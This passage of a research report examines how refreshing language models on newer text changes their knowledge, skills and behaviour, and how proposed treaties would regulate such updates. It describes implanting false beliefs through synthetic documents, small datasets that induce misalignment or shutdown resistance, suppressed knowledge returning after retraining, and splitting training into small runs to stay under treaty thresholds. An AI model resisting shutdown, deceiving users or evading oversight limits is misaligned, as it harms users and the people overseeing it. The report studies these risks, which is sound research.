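The last three set-ups all involve more updates to the weights than the first, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the number of updates is what matters. A real refresh involves many updates, but it also mixes new facts with familiar ones, which helped considerably in the fine-tuning experiments. When some of the questions about an attribute still concerned familiar people, accuracy declined slowly at first and dropped sharply only once unfamiliar people dominated. Without familiar people, even a few new facts did serious damage. Web crawls repeat many old pages, as Öncel and colleagues found, so most types of fact in a refresh should include familiar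 examples. A completely new type, such as the results of a competition that did not exist before the cutoff, would have none.

The errors spread through similar wording more than through similar meaning. After training on unfamiliar facts in one reasoning task, the model's accuracy fell by 26% on that task, by 17% on questions that used almost the same words but asked something different, and by 7% on questions that asked the same thing in different words. The researchers traced the errors to the model's attention, which gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words after the model learned unfamiliar facts.

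This damage is partly reversible. When familiar facts made up the last 20% of the training data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Even when they made up only the last 5%, they helped more than the same facts shuffled throughout the data. Putting familiar facts at the end also helped with attributes that those facts did not cover, so the model was doing more than relearning lost answers.

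### Claims that a model treats as true

A model can also learn a claim from documents and then act on it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Meta's assistant model Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they had another language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained the assistant to predict the next word in these documents and in 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from invented events after the model's cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to absurdities, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

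The researchers define belief depth as the extent to which a claim works like the model's genuine knowledge, and they measured it in three ways.

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it. After training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget.
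- **Robustness** is whether the claim survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.
- **Internal representation** is whether the model's internal vectors for the claim resemble those for true statements. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones by reading those vectors.

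Synthetic documents did well on all three measures, except with the most absurd claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. Instructions in the prompt produced similar behaviour at first, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. AlphaEdit, the editing method that best preserved mathematical ability in Ren and colleagues' tests, did poorly throughout. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not reliably lead a model to reject the false claim. In families of models with 1 to 72 billion weights, larger models held the claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

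The invented events from after the cutoff most resemble the content of a refresh, and they were also the hardest to tell apart from real knowledge. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, probes trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them but missed every after-cutoff event and three of the five false events from before the cutoff. A refresh would therefore probably give a model facts that work like the rest of its knowledge.

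Models learn false claims just as easily. They typically began to treat a claim as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the 6 billion tokens in Öncel and colleagues' smaller refresh. Whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made little difference, while consistency and clear repetition mattered much more. Since real web pages contradict one another, a false story would probably need more repetition on the web than in this experiment.

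Implanted facts also changed which subjects the models mentioned. A model trained only on documents claiming excellent trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text made this less frequent. Starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict reduced it further, although the model still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. This gives developers another reason to use a broad mix of text when refreshing a model's knowledge.

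### Old bird names

Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed in December 2025 that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on subjects unrelated to the training data. In the experiments described so far, the effects stayed fairly close to the subject of that data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used. After three passes through the data, the model often answered questions unrelated to birds as though it were the nineteenth century. When asked how many states the US has, it said 38, and it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

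Other small datasets had similar effects. A model trained to use the old German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia behaved as though it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. One trained to name only Israeli dishes gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Another was trained on 90 individually harmless answers that matched details of Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. It took on his persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning that it acted against what its developers and users want. Some of the experiments gave similar results on open models, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4.1.

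Betley and colleagues explain the bird-name result with Bayes' rule, treating training as a choice between hypotheses about who is speaking:

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) · P(h)

Here D is the training data, h is a hypothesis about the assistant, and P(h) is how readily the model adopts h before training. Suppose a nineteenth-century speaker would give an old bird name half the time and a modern assistant would do so once in a hundred times. Ten examples would then favour the nineteenth-century speaker by a factor of 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. A modern assistant that used old names only for birds would fit the data just as well as the nineteenth-century speaker, so the choice between them depends on P(h). The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1's pretraining data contained many nineteenth-century speakers and none who were modern except when naming birds. They offer this as an explanation after the fact and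 do not claim that it can predict the effects of a new dataset.

A refresh depends on a mild version of the same effect, because text from 2026 should lead a model to answer as though it were 2026. But the model may also learn unintended associations from that text.

### Side effects in bulk

Until recently researchers knew of fewer than a hundred such datasets, which they had built by hand or found by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search and produced 6,575. Each dataset had to read like ordinary post-training data and increase one of eight target behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm, and the effect had to surprise someone who read the data.

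One of their search methods starts with short descriptions of datasets, some on ordinary subjects such as financial advice. A language model writes about 150 questions and answers from each description, and the researchers fine-tune a model with 1.7 billion weights on them. They test this model for the target behaviour, and other language models rate how natural and how surprising the data is. The method keeps the best descriptions, makes small changes to them and repeats the process. Stronger models that were not used in the search then score the remaining datasets again. Many of the datasets also had the intended effect on larger models and models from other families.

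Ye and colleagues then showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets and asked them to identify a behaviour that each would induce in a model. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right in 86%. People are therefore poor at reading a training set and predicting its effect on a model, and language models are better at it.

The researchers searched for side effects, so the size of their collection does not show how often ordinary data has them. The bar for inclusion was also fairly low. A dataset counted if it raised the behaviour's score above the original model's margin of error and at least three answers showed the behaviour. But side effects also occur when no one is looking for them. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest,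 which the company discovered only after release.

### Text about AI

According to Betley and colleagues, text about how assistants behave is the most likely to change an assistant's behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tests this directly. The team trained versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the content about AI.

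The researchers tested behaviour with 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two options. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. The misaligned option is always tempting because it would help with many different goals. For 2,671 questions, which drew on articles about AI safety, the researchers generated thousands of synthetic documents describing AIs in similar scenarios. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, and used these to test whether effects generalise.

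| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time. The 45% rate for ordinary web text is close to that, which suggests near indifference more than a leaning towards misbehaviour. By the same measure, the documents about misaligned AIs had little effect on the model. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to scenarios they did not cover.

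The comparison between the first two rows is the most relevant to a refresh because it concerns text that people wrote. To make the filtered version, Tice and colleagues removed documents that discussed AI in general or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. These made up about 9% of the pretraining documents. The filter removed favourable and neutral text as well as unfavourable text, so the experiment does not show which kind made the difference. The team also trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of the gap may be chance.

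The web text came from a collection published in 2024. Later crawls presumably contain much more about AI systems, including accounts of how they cheated, deceived or resisted control. Ye and colleagues' paper and Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 are examples. A developer who trains a model on web text from 2026 to update its knowledge of elections will also train it on these accounts, unless the developer filters them out. But filtering would leave the model ignorant of a subject that users ask about.

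A refresh comes late in training, when new documents can change behaviour more. In a further experiment, Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished pretraining and continued its training on one billion tokens, half from synthetic documents about AI and half replayed from earlier training. Before post-training, the documents added late changed behaviour more than the same kind of documents spread throughout pretraining. This was true of documents about both good and bad behaviour.

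### From concentrated data to ordinary news

These experiments used much more concentrated data than a refresh would. The bird-name dataset contained only bird names, half the text in each of Slocum's runs was about a single claim, and Ye and colleagues selected their datasets because they had side effects. A refresh mixes millions of pages on many subjects, which should weaken most of the effects. The evidence from Dang and from Slocum supports this, since mixing in familiar facts or ordinary web pages reduced the damage.

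Mixing the new text with other data does not remove all of these effects. Sun and colleagues still found the link between surprise and priming when the model saw the surprising text once in every 50 batches, or one example in 400. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that synthetic documents making up about 1% of the text cut misaligned choices by four-fifths. The effect also depends on how consistent the material is, and a subject that makes up a small share of a refresh can still have a large and consistent body of text.

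If 9% of Öncel and colleagues' 6 billion tokens discussed AI, as in the pretraining text that Tice and colleagues filtered, that would be roughly 540 million tokens. Tice and colleagues used a similar amount, 500 million synthetic tokens, in their late experiment on a model of similar size. The effect of a real refresh would probably be considerably smaller, though, because ordinary articles mention AI in many ways, often in passing, whereas the synthetic documents described AIs making choices much like those in the test and explained the reasons. The synthetic documents also made up half of the late training text, while text about AI would make up only about a tenth of the refresh.

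The format of the training data probably matters too. In the bird-name and business-skill cases, the data consisted of answers the assistant was supposed to give, so it was direct evidence of the assistant's character. A news article about an earthquake provides no such evidence. If Betley and colleagues' explanation is right, most of the data in a refresh should barely affect an assistant's character, with reporting on AI as the main exception.

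None of these experiments trained a model on a few months of ordinary news and then tested its choices. Öncel and colleagues' refresh used the most similar data, but their thirteen general tests measured knowledge and skills, not refusal, flattery or deception. The closest evidence on behaviour is the filtering result, which comes from training from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Whether a real refresh measurably changes behaviour therefore remains an open question. Testing this would take little computing, as Öncel and colleagues' refreshes did, and the test could use the questions that Tice and colleagues have published.

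### What post-training removes

If a developer refreshes a base model and then repeats the post-training, as Öncel and colleagues recommend, this may undo some of the side effects. Tice and colleagues gave all four versions of their model the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced misaligned choices in the models that had made the most of them, but differences remained. With a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had also read about well-behaved AIs. Adding the documents about well-behaved AIs only at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with 15.2% and 13.2% misaligned choices after post-training in the test that compared the two.

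Bad examples had less consistent effects. The model that had read about misaligned AIs throughout pretraining ended up less misaligned after post-training than the model trained on ordinary web text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added such documents at other stages, some of the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training. Timing therefore matters as well as content, and the researchers have no clear explanation for why.

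Post-training also works best on the problems it addresses. The model with the lowest score before post-training became slightly worse afterwards. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples, which mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests and did not cover deception or the pursuit of power. A developer can write examples against a side effect it expects, but the results from Ye and colleagues suggest that people often fail to predict which one will occur. Betley and colleagues similarly note that a known remedy, telling the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is deliberate, requires knowing in advance what that behaviour will be.

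These are small models, and their post-training was simpler than that of commercial ones. It included no reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces its successes. The test consisted of single questions with two options. The documents about well-behaved AIs, though chosen only to change behaviour, also lowered the average score on seven tests of knowledge and skills from 0.49 to between 0.45 and 0.47.

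If a developer instead refreshes a finished assistant, the new training comes after post-training and may weaken its effects. Ji and colleagues (2025), cited by Tice and colleagues, found that language models resist changes made after pretraining and tend to revert to earlier behavior when trained further. This is consistent with the loss of instruction-following that Zheng and colleagues saw when they updated finished assistants.

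## How new skills arrive with new text

A refresh can also add skills in three ways. The new text may contain worked examples of how to do something. It may contain facts that give the model an ability once it learns them. The developer may also train the refreshed model on other material before releasing it, so users receive all the changes at once.

### Which documents teach a model to reason

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced models' answers back to the pretraining documents that influenced them. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the models' pretraining text. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic,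 the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

The exact way to measure a document's influence on an answer would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here f(θ) is the log-probability the model gives to its answer, L(x, θ) is the training loss on document x, and H is the curvature of the total training loss at the current weights. −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ) estimates how the weights would move if document x counted for slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇f(θ) turns that movement into a change in the log-probability of the answer. The team divided each score by the answer's −log p so that scores for long and short answers could be compared.

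For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents (the top 0.01%) for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For reasoning questions, the answer appeared there twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. However, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the result of at least one step elsewhere in the sample, outside the top 500.

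For reasoning questions, documents were useful for the procedures they contained. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though the numbers differed. Documents that gave the method for calculating a slope, as a formula or program code, ranked among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Control questions that only looked like the reasoning questions mostly did not show this pattern.

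Wikipedia and trivia pages were among the most influential sources for factual questions. For reasoning questions, the main sources were mathematics, scientific papers, code and StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. StackExchange supplied ten times as many of the top-ranked documents as expected from its share of the text.

The sample covers only a small part of the pretraining text, so the models might depend on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant. The mathematics questions were also easy, and a document's influence carried over between questions of the same type but not between types.

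If the result holds more widely, an article about an election teaches a model mainly about that election, while a page of worked solutions slightly improves its performance on every problem of that type. A developer who wanted only to update facts could then train on news and encyclopaedias and leave out mathematics, code and question-and-answer sites. But Zheng and colleagues found that training on narrow, news-like text damages other abilities. A model can also learn from short passages that are unrelated to the rest of the document. Rathi and Radford recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them.

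Text can teach skills even when it contains no facts about the world. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before giving them ordinary text, and found that this improved later training on language, code and mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found in similar experiments that particular kinds of algorithmic data improve particular reasoning abilities.

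### Training on a specialist subject

Developers deliberately use new text to teach skills during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which they continue next-word training on selected, high-quality text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wang et al., 2025) found that mid-training Llama models on good mathematical text substantially improved their mathematics, both immediately and after later reinforcement learning. For *K2-V2* (2025), an open model, developers collected more than 250 million distinct mathematical problems for mid-training and had two other companies' models write out solutions with their reasoning.

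*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) gives scores for Alibaba's general model Qwen2.5-7B, its mathematics counterpart Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a general Qwen model with twice as many weights.

| Test | General, 7 billion weights | Mathematics, 7 billion weights | General, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 11.6 | 21.6 | 23.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 59.1 | 62.1 | 64.2 |
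| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 7.8 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 26.8 | 42.7 | 30.2 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 37.5 | 29.8 | 49.2 |
| Healthcare exam questions (HeadQA) | 38.4 | 27.9 | 37.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 47.4 | 32.2 | 57.2 |

The mathematics model nearly matched the larger general model at Olympiad problems and programming, and did much better than both general models at planning. Adding a large amount of mathematical text might therefore improve skills in other subjects. But the mathematics model did much worse than its general counterpart on science, healthcare and following instructions, which looks like the forgetting that narrow training tends to cause.

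This comparison of two released models was not a controlled experiment, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also cites evidence that the pretraining text of several models, including early versions of Qwen, contained parts of widely used tests, so some of the higher scores could come from memorized answers. A general refresh would contain a much smaller share of mathematics, so any such gain should be smaller.

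Mathematics is still easy to find in ordinary web text. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) extracted 133 billion tokens of it from Common Crawl, about 22 times the size of Öncel and colleagues' smaller refresh.

### AI-written text in recent crawls

Recent crawls contain more text written by AI systems, which can produce worked solutions far faster than people can. Refreshing a model on pages from 2026 might therefore improve its reasoning more than refreshing it on the same amount of text from 2020.

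In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of pages in the August 2026 Common Crawl release contained AI-written or AI-edited text, compared with almost none before 2022. They ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 releases and corrected for false positives and false negatives. The share has been rising by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

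New pages probably contain more AI writing than that. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI writing in 35% of the English pages in the July 2026 crawl that were dated after ChatGPT's release. Only 10–15% of pages carry a date, though, and they are not a random sample of the web.

Much of this text seems unlikely to teach reasoning. Almost four-fifths of the increase that Visokay and colleagues measured came from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as personal pages, local organisations and small businesses, including a dog-walking service and a hair salon. AI-written text was also less common on university and government sites than on commercial ones. Neither study counted worked solutions or trained a model on the pages.

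When Öncel and colleagues refreshed models on crawls up to June 2025, average general scores barely moved at the learning rates that best updated the models' facts, so there is little sign of a general gain in reasoning. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* shows that documents in three filtered web collections have become easier to compress over the years. This could be because the writing has become more formulaic, and it doesn't imply that the text teaches reasoning better.

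It is still unclear whether recent crawls raise reasoning scores. To test this directly, researchers could continue pretraining two copies of one model, one on text from an old crawl and the other on the same amount of text from a recent crawl, then give them problems written after both crawls. The problems need to be new because published tests leak onto the web. A recent crawl may contain answers to tests that didn't exist when the old one was made, and a model could score higher by remembering them. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of English-French models, reports that some filters meant to select high-quality pages also tend to increase the share of leaked test questions.

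### When knowing the facts is the ability

Some abilities, such as passing a medical exam, depend heavily on knowing particular facts. Experiments that train a new model without text on a subject show how much of an ability comes from that text.

In the largest such experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, aiming to keep them from learning hazardous biology. The stricter of their two main filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A second filter used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents in the final stage.

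The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version that scores each option separately, so that the model cannot compare them.

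According to EleutherAI's model page for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the stricter filter lowered accuracy on the first version of the biology questions from 43.0% to 35.4%. On the second version, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. The average on four general tests was 56.1% without the filter and 55.5% with it. A model trained with the gentler filter averaged 57.9%, so small differences in this average probably mean little. The unfiltered model was not very good at the biology questions to begin with, so the experiment removed a modest ability and cannot show how much filtering would remove from a far more capable model.

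O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 305 million tokens of scientific papers on the subject. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project, reports that scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia text instead did not raise their scores on the biology test.

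The result was different for an unfiltered model whose biology knowledge the researchers had suppressed after training. They used circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal vectors when it processes text on a chosen subject. The suppression quickly failed, even when the further training used only Wikipedia text. A refresh could therefore restore a suppressed ability without adding any text on the subject. The developer would need to repeat the suppression after each refresh and test whether it worked.

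The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was supplied to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant abstract. By this test, the filter had withheld facts, much as an old model lacks knowledge of a newly published software flaw. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had read the abstract, so the result shows reading comprehension more than practical ability.

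Rathi and Radford ran a similar experiment with medicine, training models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, the dataset Öncel and colleagues used. The largest models trained without medical text scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. Their free-form answers to common health questions were ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model.

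Rathi and Radford reduced medical ability most by removing individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Models evidently learn much of their medicine from passages in documents that are mainly about something else, so choosing refresh pages by topic would not keep a subject out.

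These experiments withheld a whole subject, whereas a refresh usually adds a few months of text to a model already trained on the rest, so the gain in an established field should be small. It could be much larger in a field that has changed a lot since the cutoff, or one that the developer filtered out of the original training data. To keep a filtered field out, the developer would have to apply the same filter to every refresh.

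Filtering may work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it suppresses precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not tendencies such as producing toxic text, which need no precise knowledge. They cite experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. Tice and colleagues' results partly conflict with this, because their model trained without most discussion of AI made fewer misaligned choices.

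### Changes that ship together

Users usually receive a refreshed model only after further training, and a single release can combine newer text with many other changes. In January 2025, OpenAI moved the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4o, then its main model for ChatGPT, from November 2023 to June 2024. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the same update made the model better at mathematics, science, coding and understanding images, and made it use more emoji. OpenAI credited the newer text with more current answers and better-framed web searches, but gave no cause for the other changes and reported no scores.

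In May 2025, GitHub released a new version of the code-completion model in its programming assistant, Copilot. *GPT-4o Copilot May update* describes the model as "mid-trained", with a cutoff of March 2025, and improved by reinforcement learning in response to user feedback. GitHub reported more useful suggestions but did not compare the effects of mid-training and reinforcement learning. The suggestions may have become more useful because the model knew the current versions of libraries, because mid-training included more good code, or because reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of suggestion that programmers accept.

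In one example from 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 combined a later knowledge cutoff with better coding. OpenAI's notes for 2026, up to 28 May, list several changes to tone and style but no cutoffs, so they don't show whether any update included newer text.

Bundling also makes it harder to undo one change and keep the others. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to solve scientific and mathematical problems better and to guide conversations more actively. Four days later it reverted the update because the model had become too agreeable, which presumably also removed the improvements in problem-solving.

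To find out which step caused a change, a developer needs models that differ in one step at a time. Suppose a company refreshes its base model and also revises its post-training. Let s(b, p) be a model's score on a mathematics test, where b is the old or new base and p is the old or new post-training. Published results give at most the difference s(new, new) − s(old, old), but explaining that difference also requires s(new, old) and s(old, new).

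For example, suppose the original assistant scores 60 and the released one scores 70. If the new base with the old post-training scores 61, and the old base with the new post-training scores 66, the refresh adds one point by itself and the post-training adds six. The remaining three points appear only when the company combines the new base with the new post-training. If the scores of 61 and 66 were swapped, the refresh would be the larger cause, but the release notes would be identical.

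Such combined effects are plausible, since mathematical text improved the Llama models both before and after reinforcement learning. A refresh could add an ability that is hard to see until after post-training, so a developer who tests only the base model could underestimate it.

Developers can run this comparison because they have the intermediate models, while outsiders usually have only the released versions. Öncel and colleagues did part of it by giving refreshed and original base models the same post-training. Even developers may find the differences hard to describe. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it wrote that measuring and communicating changes in model behaviour in detail was "an ongoing area of research".

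## What ban proposals and existing rules say about model updates

Regulators usually have to decide whether a rule covers a model update before anyone has run the experiments that could show which step of the update changed the model. Most rules and proposals that affect refreshes therefore rely on something easier to check, mainly the amount of computing used, and only a few depend on what the model has learned.

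### A treaty that limits further training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for a ban. It is a full draft treaty from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, and a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues describe its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

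The treaty's definitions cover any refresh that trains the weights. They define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Any run after a model's pretraining is post-training, and so is any training of a model created before the treaty takes effect. Continued pretraining on last month's news would therefore be post-training under the treaty, although researchers normally use that word more narrowly. The content of the training text makes no difference. Knowledge editing probably counts as training too, since methods such as ROME search for the new values they write into the weights. Retrieval falls outside the definition because it does not change the weights.

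The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³. Only runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The training limit is slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A developer with an outdated model of that size could not train a new one to replace it, and could only move its knowledge cutoff forward by training it further.

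Scher and colleagues justify the lower limit for post-training by noting that, by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many have public weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them but can prevent large modifications. According to the commentary, the limit is meant for these older models, but the article itself covers post-training of any model. Under that wording, a small model trained after the treaty takes effect would face the same limit when its developer refreshed it.

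They would have preferred to limit what models can do rather than the computing used to train them, but they chose computing because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. An exemption for refreshes that leave skills unchanged would have the same problem.

### How much recent text fits under the limits

The earlier estimate of 6 FLOP per weight per token converts these limits into amounts of text. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and computing how the weights should change takes about four more. For large models that use only some of their weights for each token, only the active weights count.

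Öncel and colleagues' smaller refresh of Llama-3.1-8B used about 3% of the compute at which monitoring would start. Their larger collection held 40 billion tokens, and the table shows how the treaty would treat a refresh of that size on models of different sizes.

| Active weights | Monitoring starts at | Ban starts at | A refresh of 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 210 billion tokens | 2.1 trillion tokens | Free (1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP) |
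| 100 billion | 17 billion tokens | 170 billion tokens | Needs approval (2.4 × 10²² FLOP) |
| 1 trillion | 1.7 billion tokens | 17 billion tokens | Banned (2.4 × 10²³ FLOP) |

Replayed text also counts toward the limit. If half the training text were old pages, a developer with 100 billion active weights could train on only about 85 billion tokens of new text before reaching the ban. Developers of leading commercial models generally don't publish the number of active weights, so outsiders can't tell which row applies to them.

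The same limit is much looser for small models. Training Fabre and colleagues' 6-billion-weight, date-ordered model took about 9 × 10²² FLOP. The treaty would allow that much further training of an existing model of the same size, subject to approval, even though it was enough to give their model all of its general ability from scratch.

Changing a model's behaviour can take far less computing than a useful refresh. Tice and colleagues' late training on documents about AI needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Betley and colleagues' set of old bird names was far smaller. Any computing limit that allowed a useful refresh would also allow both. The treaty's limits restrict large gains in ability, its main concern, but they apply equally to a refresh and to other training of the same size.

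### What approval would involve

Before starting a training run in the monitored range, a country would have to report all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP to the treaty's technical body. The body's staff could examine the data under supervision, with safeguards against copying. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes.

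The inspectors would also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The draft does not say which techniques would be on the list, but ordinary next-word training seems likely to be included. A new method of filtering out text that teaches skills might need separate approval, because the draft counts data curation among the methods used to create frontier models.

During training, the technical body could request copies of the model and pause the run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. It could also test the finished model. Reviewers would therefore see the text of a refresh beforehand and its effects afterwards, which is most of the evidence they would need to judge whether the refresh added only facts. But the draft doesn't require that judgement. The closest it comes is a comment that reviewers could check the data for specifically dangerous tasks,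 such as automating AI research.

The technical body could also make exceptions for activities that its head considers safe, unless the United States or China vetoes them. The draft lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. It doesn't list refreshes, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the technical body could add them without amending the treaty. An exception could allow runs above the 10²⁴ limit under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored range.

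### Many small runs

Each limit applies to a single run, and no article adds up successive runs on the same model. A rolling refresh could therefore exceed the limits in total without any one run exceeding them. With 100 billion active weights, training on 15 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just under the monitoring threshold. Twelve monthly refreshes of this size take about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in total. The treaty would ban a single run of that size, but none of the monthly refreshes would need approval.

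Such a refresh might not need a monitored data centre. The treaty requires governments to put clusters larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. A monthly refresh of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would take them six to seven days, if the model fitted in their memory. A developer using a declared facility would be easier to catch, because inspectors there could require operators to declare what they run.

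The draft treaty offers some grounds for objecting to dividing training into monthly portions to stay under the thresholds. Scher and colleagues summarise the treaty as a limit on "total training FLOP", which could support adding runs together. The draft also restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", but this covers the development of new methods, and dividing ordinary training into monthly portions doesn't require any. The technical body could change the thresholds if it saw the problem, and in an emergency its head could change them immediately for 30 days.

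### A ban on AI that improves AI

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in October 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, would bar AIs from improving other AIs. This is one condition of the plan's first phase, which is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The other conditions concern AIs that break out of their environment, AIs without known bounds and AIs with superhuman general ability.

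The condition rules out a "major role" for AIs in research or development that improves AIs. A coding assistant could still correct typos or write trivial functions, but a language model could not train itself by optimising its own parameters. The condition is meant to prevent a feedback loop in which AIs improve each other faster than people can supervise, and to stop anyone from using AI to get around safety limits.

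One critic objected that nobody could draw a workable line between a major and a minor role for AI. Many programmers let an AI write the first version of a function and then edit it. They could have done the work alone, only more slowly, so at some point the time saved might amount to a major contribution. Even a short program that searches for good training settings could fall on either side of the line. Developers would also have strong reasons to push against it, since improving AIs is their business. The critic expected the condition to be either too restrictive to adopt or too weak to matter, and thought other measures would deal better with people who misuse AI in this way.

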